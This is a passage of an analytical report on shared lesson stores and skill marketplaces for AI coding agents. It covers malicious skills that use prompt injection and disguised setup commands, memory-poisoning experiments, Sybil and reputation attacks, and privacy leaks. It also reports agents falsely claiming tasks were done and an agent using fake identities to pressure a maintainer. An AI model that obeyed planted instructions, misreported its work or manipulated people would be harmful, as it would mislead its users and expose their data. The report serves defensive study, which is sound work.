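Attacks have been far more common in marketplaces for skills. Snyk (2026), a security company, scanned 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. Its reviewers confirmed that 76 of the skills, or 1.9%, were malicious. These skills stole passwords, installed programs that gave an attacker access to the machine, or sent out private data. Eight were still available when Snyk published its results on 5 February.

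Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.8%. Many of these flaws were careless rather than malicious, such as an access key left in the text. Snyk found signs of prompt injection in only 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub. These findings don't support the headline of its report, which gives 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection and 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads.

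*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later paper by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and other members of the same team, also reports passwords and keys left in 34 skills on ClawHub, or 0.7%, whereas the February report gives 10.9%. Snyk sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. The 76 confirmed cases are more reliable than the totals for flaws, because a person checked each one.

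The true number of malicious skills was probably higher than 76, since the reviewers checked only skills that the scanners had flagged. But there may have been far fewer attackers, because Snyk counted copies of the same skill separately if they had different names or authors, and a single account had published more than 40 skills that followed one pattern. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a set of malicious skills for testing defences, cites a later, larger campaign on ClawHub, in which the security team Antiy CERT documented 1,184 malicious skills disguised as legitimate plugins.

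Setup instructions were a common way to deliver the attacks. Some skills told the agent to download a program from an outside site before using the skill, and that program was malware. Others included a setup command with disguised code that sent out the user's data. All 76 skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Snyk gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to ignore security warnings and then run a harmful script.

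Publishing on ClawHub required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, and nobody reviewed skills before they went live. By contrast, Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think selection by community and popularity may explain this, but they didn't scan the rest, so they can't say whether skills.sh as a whole is safer. They also warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and that some malicious skills had been downloaded many times before they were removed.

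Some skills can also change after a user has installed them. About 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub fetched and used content from an outside address while running. One of them, from Moltbook, the social network for agents, had the agent check every few hours for new instructions and download them. Whoever controlled Moltbook's server could have sent new instructions to every agent with the skill, and a reviewer who had approved the original version would not have seen them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't claim that Moltbook abused this.

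## Shared lessons that are wrong, by mistake or by design

A shared lesson can harm the agents that retrieve it even when its author meant well. A lesson is misleading if retrieving it makes an agent do worse than it would have done otherwise. An accurate lesson can therefore be misleading, for example by leading an agent to a bad fix. A false lesson isn't misleading in this sense if every agent ignores it.

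A lesson's effect also depends on which agent reads it. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, tested five models with and without records of earlier work. The records helped models within a certain range of ability but lowered the results of the strongest ones, though each model was run only once under each condition.

Agents' results vary from run to run, which makes the harm from bad lessons hard to measure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reuse lessons in simulated worlds and in tasks with software tools. Even without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs, so a failure after reading a lesson doesn't prove that the lesson caused it. The researchers took 355 failures that occurred with memory, on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without it, and had a language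 model compare each failure with a successful run. The model traced 52% of the failures to something in memory. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, in 41 it was valid but didn't apply, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one.

Lessons from honest authors can be misleading for four main reasons. The software may have changed since the author wrote the lesson, the advice may hold only in the author's setup, the author may have credited the wrong cause, or the fix may work but have a drawback that the author didn't notice. A single lesson can have several of these faults.

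### Lessons that are out of date

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured what happens when agents rely on experience from before a change. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar called a field "attendees" and the other called it "guests". Agents running on six models completed one task, then a similar one on either the same version or the other. The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error and ignored any field they didn't recognise.

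In one test, the documentation gave the range of a value but didn't explain what it meant. For example, it didn't say whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the most urgent. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49%. At most 6% of the experienced agents searched the documentation before making their first change. In 347 of their 348 failures with complete documentation, they told the user the task was done.

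These agents reused their own experience rather than a stranger's lesson, and the six models didn't include the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the tests closest to using a shared lesson, agents worked from written notes or saved scripts. They did 20 to 30 percentage points worse with outdated experience than with valid experience, compared with 53 points worse when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Recording the service's version in a memory file reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20. Adding a version number to every shared lesson might therefore achieve little unless something makes the agent compare it with the version in use.

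How quickly findings go out of date is less clear. For *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) reran a random sample of 400 commands that his coding agents had run over eight months to learn how something worked. Only 109 gave a usable answer, mostly because the test environment blocked the others or lacked something they needed. The original finding still held in 78 of the 109 (72%). In the other 31, a tool or library had been upgraded, or a data file or the project's own code had changed.

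Older findings were not clearly worse. Findings still held in 8 of 12 cases less than 30 days old, 31 of 40 between 30 and 90 days old, and 39 of 57 that were older. This suggests that findings become wrong because of specific updates rather than age, so a store that deleted every lesson after a fixed time would lose many good ones. But the groups are too small to rule out a moderate decline with age, and all the data come from one developer, who mostly built research prototypes. Monperrus also excluded 16,074 commands that needed the network, so the results provide almost no evidence about services such as Stripe, which the provider can change at any time.

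Honest errors also get past careful reviewers. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that looks for documentation errors whenever someone changes a project. It compares the documentation with the project's code and with outside facts, such as whether a web address works. In 6,000 recent changes to six well-known projects, including Linux and Spring Boot, it found 244 errors that the researchers judged to be real and raised 81 false alarms.

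In 81 of the 244 cases, the documentation no longer matched the code. One README, for example, said an image generator always used 30 steps, when the default was 9. Another 63 errors concerned something outside the project, such as an installation script whose URL returned an error. Most of the errors came from Ollama and AutoGPT, so the rate varies a lot between projects.

Baek and colleagues reported 66 errors to the maintainers, including some from an earlier run of the tool. By the time the paper came out, the maintainers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26. The 22 unconfirmed reports went to the maintainers of AutoGPT, Ollama and React, who hadn't responded, so no maintainer had rejected a report.

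Shared lessons may well go out of date more often than the projects' own documentation that READU checked. Linux's documentation is in the same repository as the code it describes, so a developer who changes the code can update the documentation too. But a developer who changes Stripe's interface probably doesn't know that an agent saved a lesson about it in cq.

### Lessons that fit only their author's setup

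A lesson, like Wilson's database timeout, can be right in one place and wrong in another, even within a single project. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on real bug reports from twelve Python projects. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first solved older tasks from a project while one of the systems recorded what it learned. The agent then attempted a later task from the same project.

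On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, memory raised the success rate from 35% to as much as 43%, depending on the memory system and the history. But on 76 tasks that the agent solved every time without memory, the researchers found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, about 3% of the runs on those tasks.

The most common mistake was to apply an old solution to the wrong part of the program, often after the agent had found the right files. In other cases, the memory relied on assumptions that didn't fit the current task. This happened most often when the agent had only memories of related work. cq ranks lessons largely by subject tags, so it could easily return a lesson that is about the right subject but doesn't fit the task. A stranger's lesson may also come from a different operating system or library version, which makes a mismatch more likely.

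The evidence on borrowed lessons is mixed. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), two models, GLM and LongCat, received lessons from AI research and development tasks, and each did better with its own lessons than with the other's. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that memories from several coding benchmarks consistently improved results compared with no memory. Both can be true, because borrowed lessons can help on average and still help less than an agent's own. An average improvement can also hide tasks where a lesson made the results worse.

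### Lessons that name the wrong cause

Suppose an agent's Stripe code rejects every payment notice. The agent upgrades the Stripe library and also changes the code to keep the raw message, and the test then passes. This shows only that the two changes work together, not which one fixed the problem. If the agent shares the lesson that the upgrade was the fix, the next agent will upgrade the library and still fail.

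Lee and colleagues see this as a general problem with lessons drawn from past runs. Success or failure is recorded for the whole run, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which actions mattered. In one of their simulated households, a stored lesson was that a task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run it came from contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could otherwise solve.

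Such mistakes are common when agents learn from failures. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the lessons that agents drew from failed attempts at simulated housework, customer service and online shopping. Depending on the model, the task and how the agent stored lessons, 25 to 53% of the lessons gave a wrong or unsupported cause for the failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models reviewed, the range was 25 to 39%.

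Some lessons also became too general. Between 20 and 35% of the updates dropped the conditions on an observation or stated it with unjustified certainty. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into a rule to always go back from a results page.

These rates are probably higher than for typical coding lessons, because the agents learned only from failures and weren't told whether an attempt had worked. A coding agent can often check by running a test. Learning from successful attempts gave much better results on new tasks, but a successful fix can still produce a wrong explanation, as in the Stripe example.

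A sound lesson can also get worse after it is stored. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) let four models inspect, revise and delete their own stored memories. All four at first did better than they had without memory, then peaked and declined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up doing worse than it had without memory. SAP's system also has models rewrite contributions, and Mozilla.ai wants human reviewers to combine similar lessons. Neither process necessarily involves constant revision, but a model or reviewer could still drop a condition that the lesson depends on.

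Agents can catch some of these errors if they can see where a lesson came from. Lee and colleagues found in their experiments that wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 26 of the failures they examined when agents had only the lessons, and 13 when agents could also open the original runs. cq's format has no field for such evidence, so an agent that doubts a lesson has to work out the cause again.

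### Lessons that work at a hidden cost

Harmful lessons are hardest to catch when they are true. Suppose a program can't connect to a server because it doesn't recognise the server's certificate, a digital document that lets the program verify which server it has reached. This can happen in companies whose network equipment decrypts traffic to inspect it and then presents the company's own certificate. An agent turns off the program's certificate checks, the connection works, and the agent shares the lesson that turning off certificate checks fixes this error.

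The lesson is accurate, so other agents with the same error can follow it, see the error disappear and honestly confirm that it worked. But their programs will now accept any server that answers, including one run by an attacker who can intercept the connection. The attacker can read whatever a program sends, such as access keys or customers' data, and change what it receives. The program keeps running normally, so ordinary tests will pass and the user has no obvious reason to look for a problem. In the company's case, a safe fix was to add the company's certificate to the ones the program trusts and leave the checks on.

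The certificate lesson is misleading only if doing worse includes more than failing to finish the task. Without the lesson, the agent might have found the safe fix or told the user that it couldn't connect. Either is better for the user than a program that works but exposes its data. Xu, Lee, Chen and their colleagues all measured whether agents completed tasks correctly. In an experiment like theirs, the lesson would count as helpful unless the test of correctness covered security.

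The author may have had a good reason to turn the checks off. The risk is small on a test server that runs on the developer's own machine and holds no real data. The lesson would then suit its author's setup but be risky elsewhere, and a note that it applies only to local testing would remove much of the danger. Confirmations from agents that saw the error disappear would not add this condition, a weakness the next section examines.

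### False lessons planted on purpose

An attacker could submit the same certificate lesson, hoping that other people's programs will accept a false server. Neither the lesson's wording nor a test of the connection would show whether it came from an attacker or a careless developer. Attackers can imitate the other honest errors too, for example by giving a false reason to stay on an old release with a known vulnerability.

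*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, November 2026) tested whether an agent can plant false information in a team's shared memory while helping the team succeed. Three agents running on the same model answered multiple-choice questions. Each gave an answer, read the other two, and revised its own. The majority vote then became the team's answer. If it was right, the system saved the whole discussion. Before each new question, the system showed the agents the three saved discussions whose questions were most similar to the new one, and described them as verified successes.

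One of the three agents was malicious. It had a later question in advance, along with the wrong answer to promote, but it couldn't edit the memory directly. During up to three of the ten earlier questions, it answered normally but added a false note meant for the later question. The note didn't affect the current question, so the team usually answered correctly, and the system saved the discussion, including the note.

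Ahn and Chang compared this attack with one in which the malicious agent made the same claim while the team discussed the later question. They also replaced the malicious agent with an honest one before the later question, so only the saved note could mislead the team. For questions the team answered correctly without an attack, the table shows how often it switched to the attacker's answer.

| Model and type of question | Claim made directly | Saved note, attacker absent | Saved note, attacker present |
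|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, medicine | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 2.4% | 48.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, common misconceptions | 2.1% | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, medicine | 7.6% | 64.6% | 89.9% |

The saved note was far more effective than the direct claim, even after the attacker had left. Some agents followed it even after working out the correct answer. One correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but chose the attacker's $4,738.42 because the note matched the question.

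Ahn and Chang conclude that the note gained credibility from being part of a successful discussion. This is plausible, but other differences may have contributed. The agents saw the saved note before they first answered and heard the direct claim only afterwards. Up to three saved discussions could also repeat the note. The experiment shows that planting a note in memory works much better than arguing for the same answer, but it doesn't fully establish why.

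Two measures reduced the attack's success without stopping it. One was a memory system that organises past discussions and selects from them. With GPT-5.4 nano, it lowered the success rates to between 22% and 40%. The other, tested separately with the basic memory, was another model that read the discussions afterwards and flagged suspicious ones. Counting only the attacks it missed, the success rates were 16% for reasoning, 46% for misconceptions and 67% for medicine. The model probably did worst on medicine because spotting false medical claims takes specialist knowledge.

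The system kept a record in the team's memory because of a good outcome, and other agents then trusted every statement in it. Similarly, working code in a public programming lesson can lead agents to trust a false explanation or a harmful extra step that comes with it. SAP's trust score, for instance, rewards a working example, although running the example wouldn't test the rest of the advice.

The two are quite different in other ways. The attacker knew the exact question in advance and competed with at most ten saved discussions. Someone who posts to a public store may compete with many honest lessons on the same subject and has to guess what other users will ask, though common errors are fairly easy to predict. cq units are also short, so an irrelevant note would stand out more than in a long discussion. But a contributor to cq writes the whole lesson, so doesn't need to hide anything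 in someone else's success.

Coding agents can also test advice, which the team couldn't do. Testing should stop lessons that break the program, but it wouldn't stop the certificate lesson. Ahn and Chang didn't test tool-using agents or tasks without fixed answers, and no person reviewed the records before the agents saw them. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a false lesson in a public store would succeed. The experiment better supports the narrower point that a successful task doesn't verify everything in its record.

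### How sharing changes the scale

The certificate lesson can mislead only one user's agents if it is saved as a private annotation, but in a public store it can reach everyone whose agent searches for the same error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that false content in a shared memory can spread faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain it, because every agent trusts the store.

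The lesson can also spread beyond the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how poisoned content can pass into shared files and messages between agents. A coding agent might put the advice into a program that other people copy, or into a project instruction file that later agents follow. It might also write a new lesson based on the old one, and the new lesson would look like an independent finding.

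A simple calculation illustrates the difference in scale. The figures are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose agents retrieve a misleading lesson 1,000 times a day, each time for a different task, and act on it in 40% of cases. If the store removes the lesson after three days, the number of affected tasks is

1,000 retrievals a day × 0.40 × 3 days = 1,200 tasks.

By comparison, if one user's agents retrieved a private note ten times a day under the same assumptions, the note would affect 12 tasks.

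There is little evidence on how often agents act on shared lessons. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with tools acted on the correct, latest value from memory in 30 of the 55 test episodes where they received it (55%). The tests didn't involve a public store of coding lessons, so they show only that assuming a 40% rate is not absurd.

Three days may be optimistic. Upstash took five days to fix the Context7 flaw after Noma reported it, and the three days in the calculation also include the time before anyone reports the lesson. A lesson that makes programs crash could attract complaints within hours, but the certificate lesson causes no visible failure, so it might stay up for months. At the same rate, it would have affected 12,000 tasks after 30 days.

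Many affected tasks will never lead to harm, because a program with its certificate checks off is in danger only if someone intercepts its traffic. The calculation counts the programs that an attacker could exploit, assuming each handles something worth stealing.

Deleting the lesson stops new agents from retrieving it but corrects none of the 1,200 tasks, because the programs already written still accept any server. An agent that used the lesson may also keep relying on it. *REM* notes that removing a record from memory leaves the agent's own response to that record in its history.

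To repair the damage, someone has to find the affected programs and turn the checks back on. A retraction notice could prompt users to do this, but the service can send it to the right users only if it kept a record of who retrieved the lesson. That record would also reveal what those users were working on.

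## Votes, confirmations and reputation as evidence

A store of shared lessons can't test every lesson itself, so it relies largely on reports from the agents that used them. According to Techstrong.it, Wilson summarised cq's philosophy as "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." Whether that trust is justified depends on what the reporting agent could have noticed and whether the reports come from separate sources.

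### What each signal tells a reader

A vote records only approval or disapproval. An up vote on a Stripe document could come from an agent whose code worked, or from one that found the document clear and never ran anything. To count as evidence, a vote has to be independent of the author, who may want approval, and of the votes already cast. If an agent votes for a document because 40 others did, its vote adds no evidence. Ranking also distorts the totals, because documents near the top get more readers and so more votes.

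A confirmation should be stronger evidence than a vote, because the confirming agent reports that it followed the advice and the advice worked. But the confirmation has to come from a different experience than the one that produced the lesson. If the author's agent confirms its own lesson from the same test, it only repeats one observation. The confirming agent must also have been able to notice if the advice was wrong. An agent that turned off certificate checks can honestly confirm that the error disappeared, but this is no evidence that the program is safe.

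A reputation score summarizes a contributor's past record. It is evidence about a new lesson only if the record covers similar work and the contributor had no control over the ratings. Someone with years of good answers about charting libraries may know little about payment security.

### What five confirmations are worth

The following example uses assumed figures. A lesson starts at even odds of being right. If it is right, an agent that tries it sends a confirmation 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, 30% of the time. A confirmation is therefore three times as likely if the lesson is right, and each independent confirmation multiplies the odds by three:

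3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

Odds of 243 to 1 mean a probability of 243/244, or 99.6%.

Now suppose the five agents run the same model and make the same mistakes. If a false explanation convinces one of them, it convinces them all, so their five confirmations may count as only one. That gives odds of 3 to 1 that the lesson is right, or 75%. If a single attacker runs all five agents, they will confirm the lesson whether it is right or wrong, so the odds stay even.

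Most real cases probably lie between full independence and a single shared verdict. The second and third rows of the table assume that the five agents have some chance of sharing one verdict and otherwise judge independently.

| The five confirmations | Odds that the lesson is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 10% chance of a shared verdict | 19 to 1 | 95.1% |
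| 50% chance of a shared verdict | 4.9 to 1 | 83.1% |
| Always a shared verdict | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| All from one attacker | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the 10% row, the chance of five confirmations is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.621 if the lesson is right, and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ = 0.032 if it is wrong. The ratio is about 19, so even a 10% chance of a shared verdict removes most of the evidence.

Adding more agents doesn't restore the strength of the evidence. With the same 10% chance that the agents share a verdict, 50 confirmations from 50 agents give odds of only about 3.2 to 1, which is worse than the odds from five agents who all confirm. Fifty independent agents would very rarely all confirm a lesson, even a correct one, so unanimous agreement suggests that they share a verdict.

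One model can repeat the same mistake. Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly failed to catch Bagmar and Saraf's untrusted public server in Claude Code but caught it in Copilot CLI, so a report from a different harness can add evidence even when the model is the same. Different models also share some habits, such as choosing outdated library versions, so agents on any of them might not notice a problem with a lesson that recommends an outdated version.

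The factor of three is too high for easy problems, because an agent that would probably have solved the problem anyway may also confirm a useless lesson. If agents confirm right lessons 90% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time, five independent confirmations raise the probability that a lesson is right only from 50% to 64%.

Readers also need to know how many agents tried the lesson without confirming it. In the original example, an agent that tries a lesson fails to confirm it 10% of the time if the lesson is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. Two such agents would cut the odds that the lesson is right from 243:1 to about 5:1. cq's published format has a field for the number of confirmations but none for the number of attempts. Even with that number, a missing confirmation would be hard to interpret, because the agent may have forgotten to report.

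### How cq and Stack Overflow for Agents use these signals

cq attaches its confidence score to the lesson. In his draft, Wilson recognised that the number of confirmations can mislead. He suggested that a lesson confirmed by three agents from three independent organisations might deserve more confidence than one confirmed by 800 agents from two. He also wanted the system to flag anyone who contributed a disproportionate share of the lessons on a subject.

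The scoring rule cq adopted is much simpler, because every confirmation adds 0.1. Five confirmations from one user's agents therefore raise the score as much as five from unrelated users, unless the identity system in Mozilla.ai's design is connected and distinguishes them.

The score also works poorly as a probability. If it were one, the step from 0.5 to 0.6 would multiply the odds by 1.5, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 would multiply them by 2.25, and the step from 0.9 to 1 would imply certainty. Later confirmations would therefore count for more than earlier ones, although they are more likely to repeat what is already known. The rule may still be useful for sorting search results.

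However, users could easily mistake the score for a probability. Mozilla.ai's product page, *Shared Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, shows "(70%)" beside a lesson about quoting text in a shell command. This is presumably the lesson's confidence score, which a new lesson would reach after two confirmations and no flags. Mozilla.ai has published no measurement of how many such lessons are right, though a reader could reasonably take the figure to mean seven in ten.

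The launch post on *Show HN* describes a fairly good confirmation. After Claude Code saved the lesson about outdated GitHub Actions, an agent running a different model, from OpenAI, in a different harness retrieved it for a different project. That agent looked up the latest versions on GitHub, used them and confirmed the lesson. But the same person seems to have run both agents, so a count of organisations would have recorded only one.

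Stack Overflow for Agents instead attaches reputation to contributors, and the details in its verification reports help readers judge whether two reports are separate tests. A report from a different operating system and library version is stronger evidence than one that repeats the author's setup.

Rewarding verification also gives people a reason to fake it. An agent can write that a fix worked without running anything, and a plausible report is as easy to generate as a plausible answer. Stack Overflow doesn't explain in its announcement how it distinguishes a real test from an invented one, or whether a verifier loses reputation when a post it endorsed turns out to be wrong. Agents have a reason to file many reports if the reward depends on the number, and to copy other verifiers if it depends on agreement with them. Attaching the commands, versions and test output to each report would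 make faking harder, though an agent can invent those too.

The announcement includes a picture of the profile for JonnyFive, an agent that belongs to Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, whose reputation appears as 101. Readers can see from the profile who is responsible for the agent, but not whether the agent or its owner knows anything about the subject of a given post.

### One party with many identities

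In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as many independent users. On the day cq launched, a commenter on *Show HN* asked how its network of trust could withstand a takeover by botnets. Under cq's scoring rule, five fake agents would be enough to raise a malicious lesson to the maximum score, and four false flags would lower a new, correct lesson from 0.5 to the minimum.

Wilson's draft proposes making it cheap to confirm an existing lesson but expensive to add a new one. Charging for new lessons would slow down spam, but cheap confirmations would help a Sybil attacker, who could use many fake identities to confirm the same lesson. Wilson also considered having contributors put up money that they would lose if a lesson proved bad. He warned that a wealthy company might accept the losses to promote its own products, so he wanted these stakes to count for less than independent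 confirmation and human review.

One person can manipulate some rankings without pretending to be several users. Noma Security, which found the Context7 flaw, reported that a researcher earned his library a "trending" badge and a "top 4%" ranking on Context7 through his own repeated requests. A request shows at most that somebody wanted the documentation, but Context7 counted one person's activity as popularity. Its search also ranks libraries partly by reputation.

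Noma also objected to scores based on a publisher's GitHub history. This history can show that an account has been active for years, but an attacker can build one up over time or take over somebody else's account. Even a real history of useful projects doesn't show that the owner's next set of instructions for AI agents is safe.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents outside coding and shows how widespread false ratings can become when identities cost almost nothing. The agents are listed under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains so that other software can find them, read their ratings and decide whether to use them. The study examined every rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. These blockchains held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. Anyone with a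 blockchain account can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

To find groups of related reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds, which it needs to pay transaction fees. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
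|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds suggests that accounts are related but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same exchange. The flagged share could be too high, or too low if attackers funded their accounts separately. But other evidence also points to automated ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted 29,444 ratings. The largest related groups reused the same scores and labels from agent to agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

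A few ratings were usually enough to change an agent's average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of top ratings *v* it needs to reach a threshold *t* is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 out of 100 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. In the data, the median agent needed only one. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average instead of a simple average, and limiting how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

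Not all the false ratings were self-promotion. Among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by relying on these scores. It matters for coding stores mainly because it shows how little a rating can cost compared with the possible gain. On Base, the median amount that agents had received in payments was 259 times the fee for a rating, and a malicious lesson that steals access keys could be worth far more to an attacker.

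Stack Overflow requires a person to claim each agent, which makes new identities harder to create. The company can then suspend all of a person's agents together, and could also count their votes as one. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar limit, applied to each person or group instead of each account. In its announcement, Stack Overflow doesn't mention a limit on the number of agents per person or explain whether their votes count separately.

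Requiring a human account doesn't stop someone from opening several, buying or stealing an old one, or asking friends to vouch for a post. It also doesn't prevent honest errors. If a hundred people with separate accounts use agents that run the same model, those agents may all make the same mistake.

No formula based only on who rated whom can separate honest accounts from fake ones, because an attacker could create a fake account for every honest one and have the fakes rate each other in the same pattern. The formula needs some information from outside the ratings. One option is to start from people the user already trusts, give some weight to those they vouch for, and continue outwards. A cluster of fake accounts then gets little weight unless someone in the trusted network vouches for it, but honest newcomers also start with little weight.

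Fake identities can be used to pressure a human reviewer as well as to inflate a count. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

### A contributor who behaves well until trusted

An attacker with a single identity can also build trust by behaving honestly, then exploit it later. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a defence against this. The system stores memories for several agents on one user's machine and gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. Consistent notes raise an agent's score, while contradictory or flagged notes lower it. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer add or delete memories.

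The tests used synthetic data, with ten agents per scenario and 200 operations per agent. Each agent's trust score was α/(α + β), where α grows with good signals and β with bad ones. New agents started with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.667. Agents that behaved well throughout reached about 0.95, and one that planted false content from the start fell to 0.048. In the hardest scenario, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block it.

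These results show that an agent's score falls once the system recognises its bad notes. They don't include how many bad notes the agent added before it was blocked. That number matters most to a user, since one well-placed false lesson may be enough to cause harm.

The paper describes a different scoring rule from the one in the tests, and the described rule allows a rough estimate of how many bad notes an agent could add before the system blocked it. Agents start with full trust, and each flagged note lowers the score by 0.03/(1 + 0.01*n*), where *n* is the number of signals the agent has already received. If the score can't exceed 1 and the system catches every bad note, a new agent could add about 27 bad notes, and an agent with 100 good operations could add about 53. A good record would therefore roughly double the damage an attacker could do, because the rule gives each new signal less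 weight as the record grows.

It is also optimistic to assume that every bad note gets caught. The certificate lesson contradicts nothing in the store, and other agents would confirm it in good faith, so it could raise its author's score. Bhardwaj didn't test this kind of content.

In a store that anyone can join, a blocked contributor can also return under a new name. Starting newcomers with low trust rather than full trust discourages this, but good lessons from honest newcomers then take longer to reach anyone. On Stack Overflow for Agents, an attacker would first have to build a reputation by verifying posts, and could do so by reporting accurately on lessons that work. That reputation would then give weight to a later false report.

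SuperLocalMemory records which agent created each memory, that agent's trust score at the time, and every later change with its author. If a trusted agent starts writing false notes, a user who discovers one can use this record to find everything else the agent wrote or edited. A public store would also need to record which lessons the agent had confirmed, so that it could withdraw those confirmations and recalculate the scores.

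## What queries and feedback can reveal about users

The records that help a store's operator trace a false lesson to its author also show the operator what users are working on. An agent's query shows which library its user needs, and often what for. Feedback and shared lessons can contain code, error messages, internal names and access keys. An account, machine identifier or network address can then connect any of this to a person or company.

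A series of queries can reveal a plan, even though a single query rarely matters. Suppose a company's agents request documentation for a Brazilian payment system, a Portuguese translation service and a Brazilian tax calculator in the same week. Anyone who can tell that the requests came from one company can guess that it is preparing to sell in Brazil. Without a shared identifier, the requests appear to come from three unrelated users.

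### One error report, line by line

In the earlier Stripe example, an agent's code rejected every payment notice. Suppose the agent works for a developer whose client is a clinic, and the agent includes its error report in a shared lesson. The names and details below are invented.

| Part of the report | What it reveals | What remains without keys and contact details |
|---|---|---|
| "Harbour Clinic refunds failing since Tuesday's server move" | The client, the feature and a recent change | Everything |
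| /home/mkowalski/harbour-clinic/billing/refunds.py, line 88 | The developer's user name and the layout of the project | Everything |
| "Signature does not match payload" | The check that failed | Everything |
| The signing key, printed in full | A secret that lets others forge payment notices | Nothing |
| pay-staging.harbourclinic.internal | The name and purpose of an internal server | Everything |
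| A patient's email address and a refund of $240 | Personal data of someone who never used the agent | The refund and its amount |
| Python 3.12, Flask 3.0 and the Stripe library's version | Software that an attacker could check for known flaws | Everything |

Removing the key and the email address from the report prevents the most immediate harm, but the report still identifies the developer and the client, and shows that the clinic's refunds are broken.

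OpenJarvis, another agent tool, has a stricter process, running two filters on its usage data before anything leaves the user's machine. The first uses more than 20 patterns to find and drop personal data, including file paths, email addresses and keys. The second accepts only approved fields with the right type of value. OpenJarvis also sends only the general class of an error, not its full trace. Under these rules, little of the clinic's report would remain except the type of failure and perhaps the software versions.

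The second filter works because usage data fits into fixed fields. A lesson needs free text, so a service that collects lessons has to rely more on patterns, or on a person or language model to read the text. Patterns miss a lot. OpenJarvis drops machine names that look personal, such as alice-macbook.local, but a filter might miss the clinic's server name. The words "Harbour Clinic" in an ordinary sentence match no general pattern for a secret. A person at the company would recognise them immediately, and a language model might recognise them too.

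Harmless details can also identify someone in combination. Suppose a store has 20,000 users, of whom 10% use Stripe. If 10% of those also use Flask, 5% of the remainder have the same version of the Stripe library, and one in ten of those works on refunds for a clinic, then

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 user.

These shares are assumptions, and real ones would overlap in complicated ways. But the calculation shows why a lesson can identify its author without containing a name.

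### What leaves the user's machine

The services differ most in how they handle queries. Context Hub's search runs locally, so the search words don't have to leave the machine. The operator of the network that delivers the documents can still see which ones a machine downloads. Chub, an independent rewrite of Context Hub's client program, can also download the full collection, which lets an agent read from that copy without revealing which document it needed.

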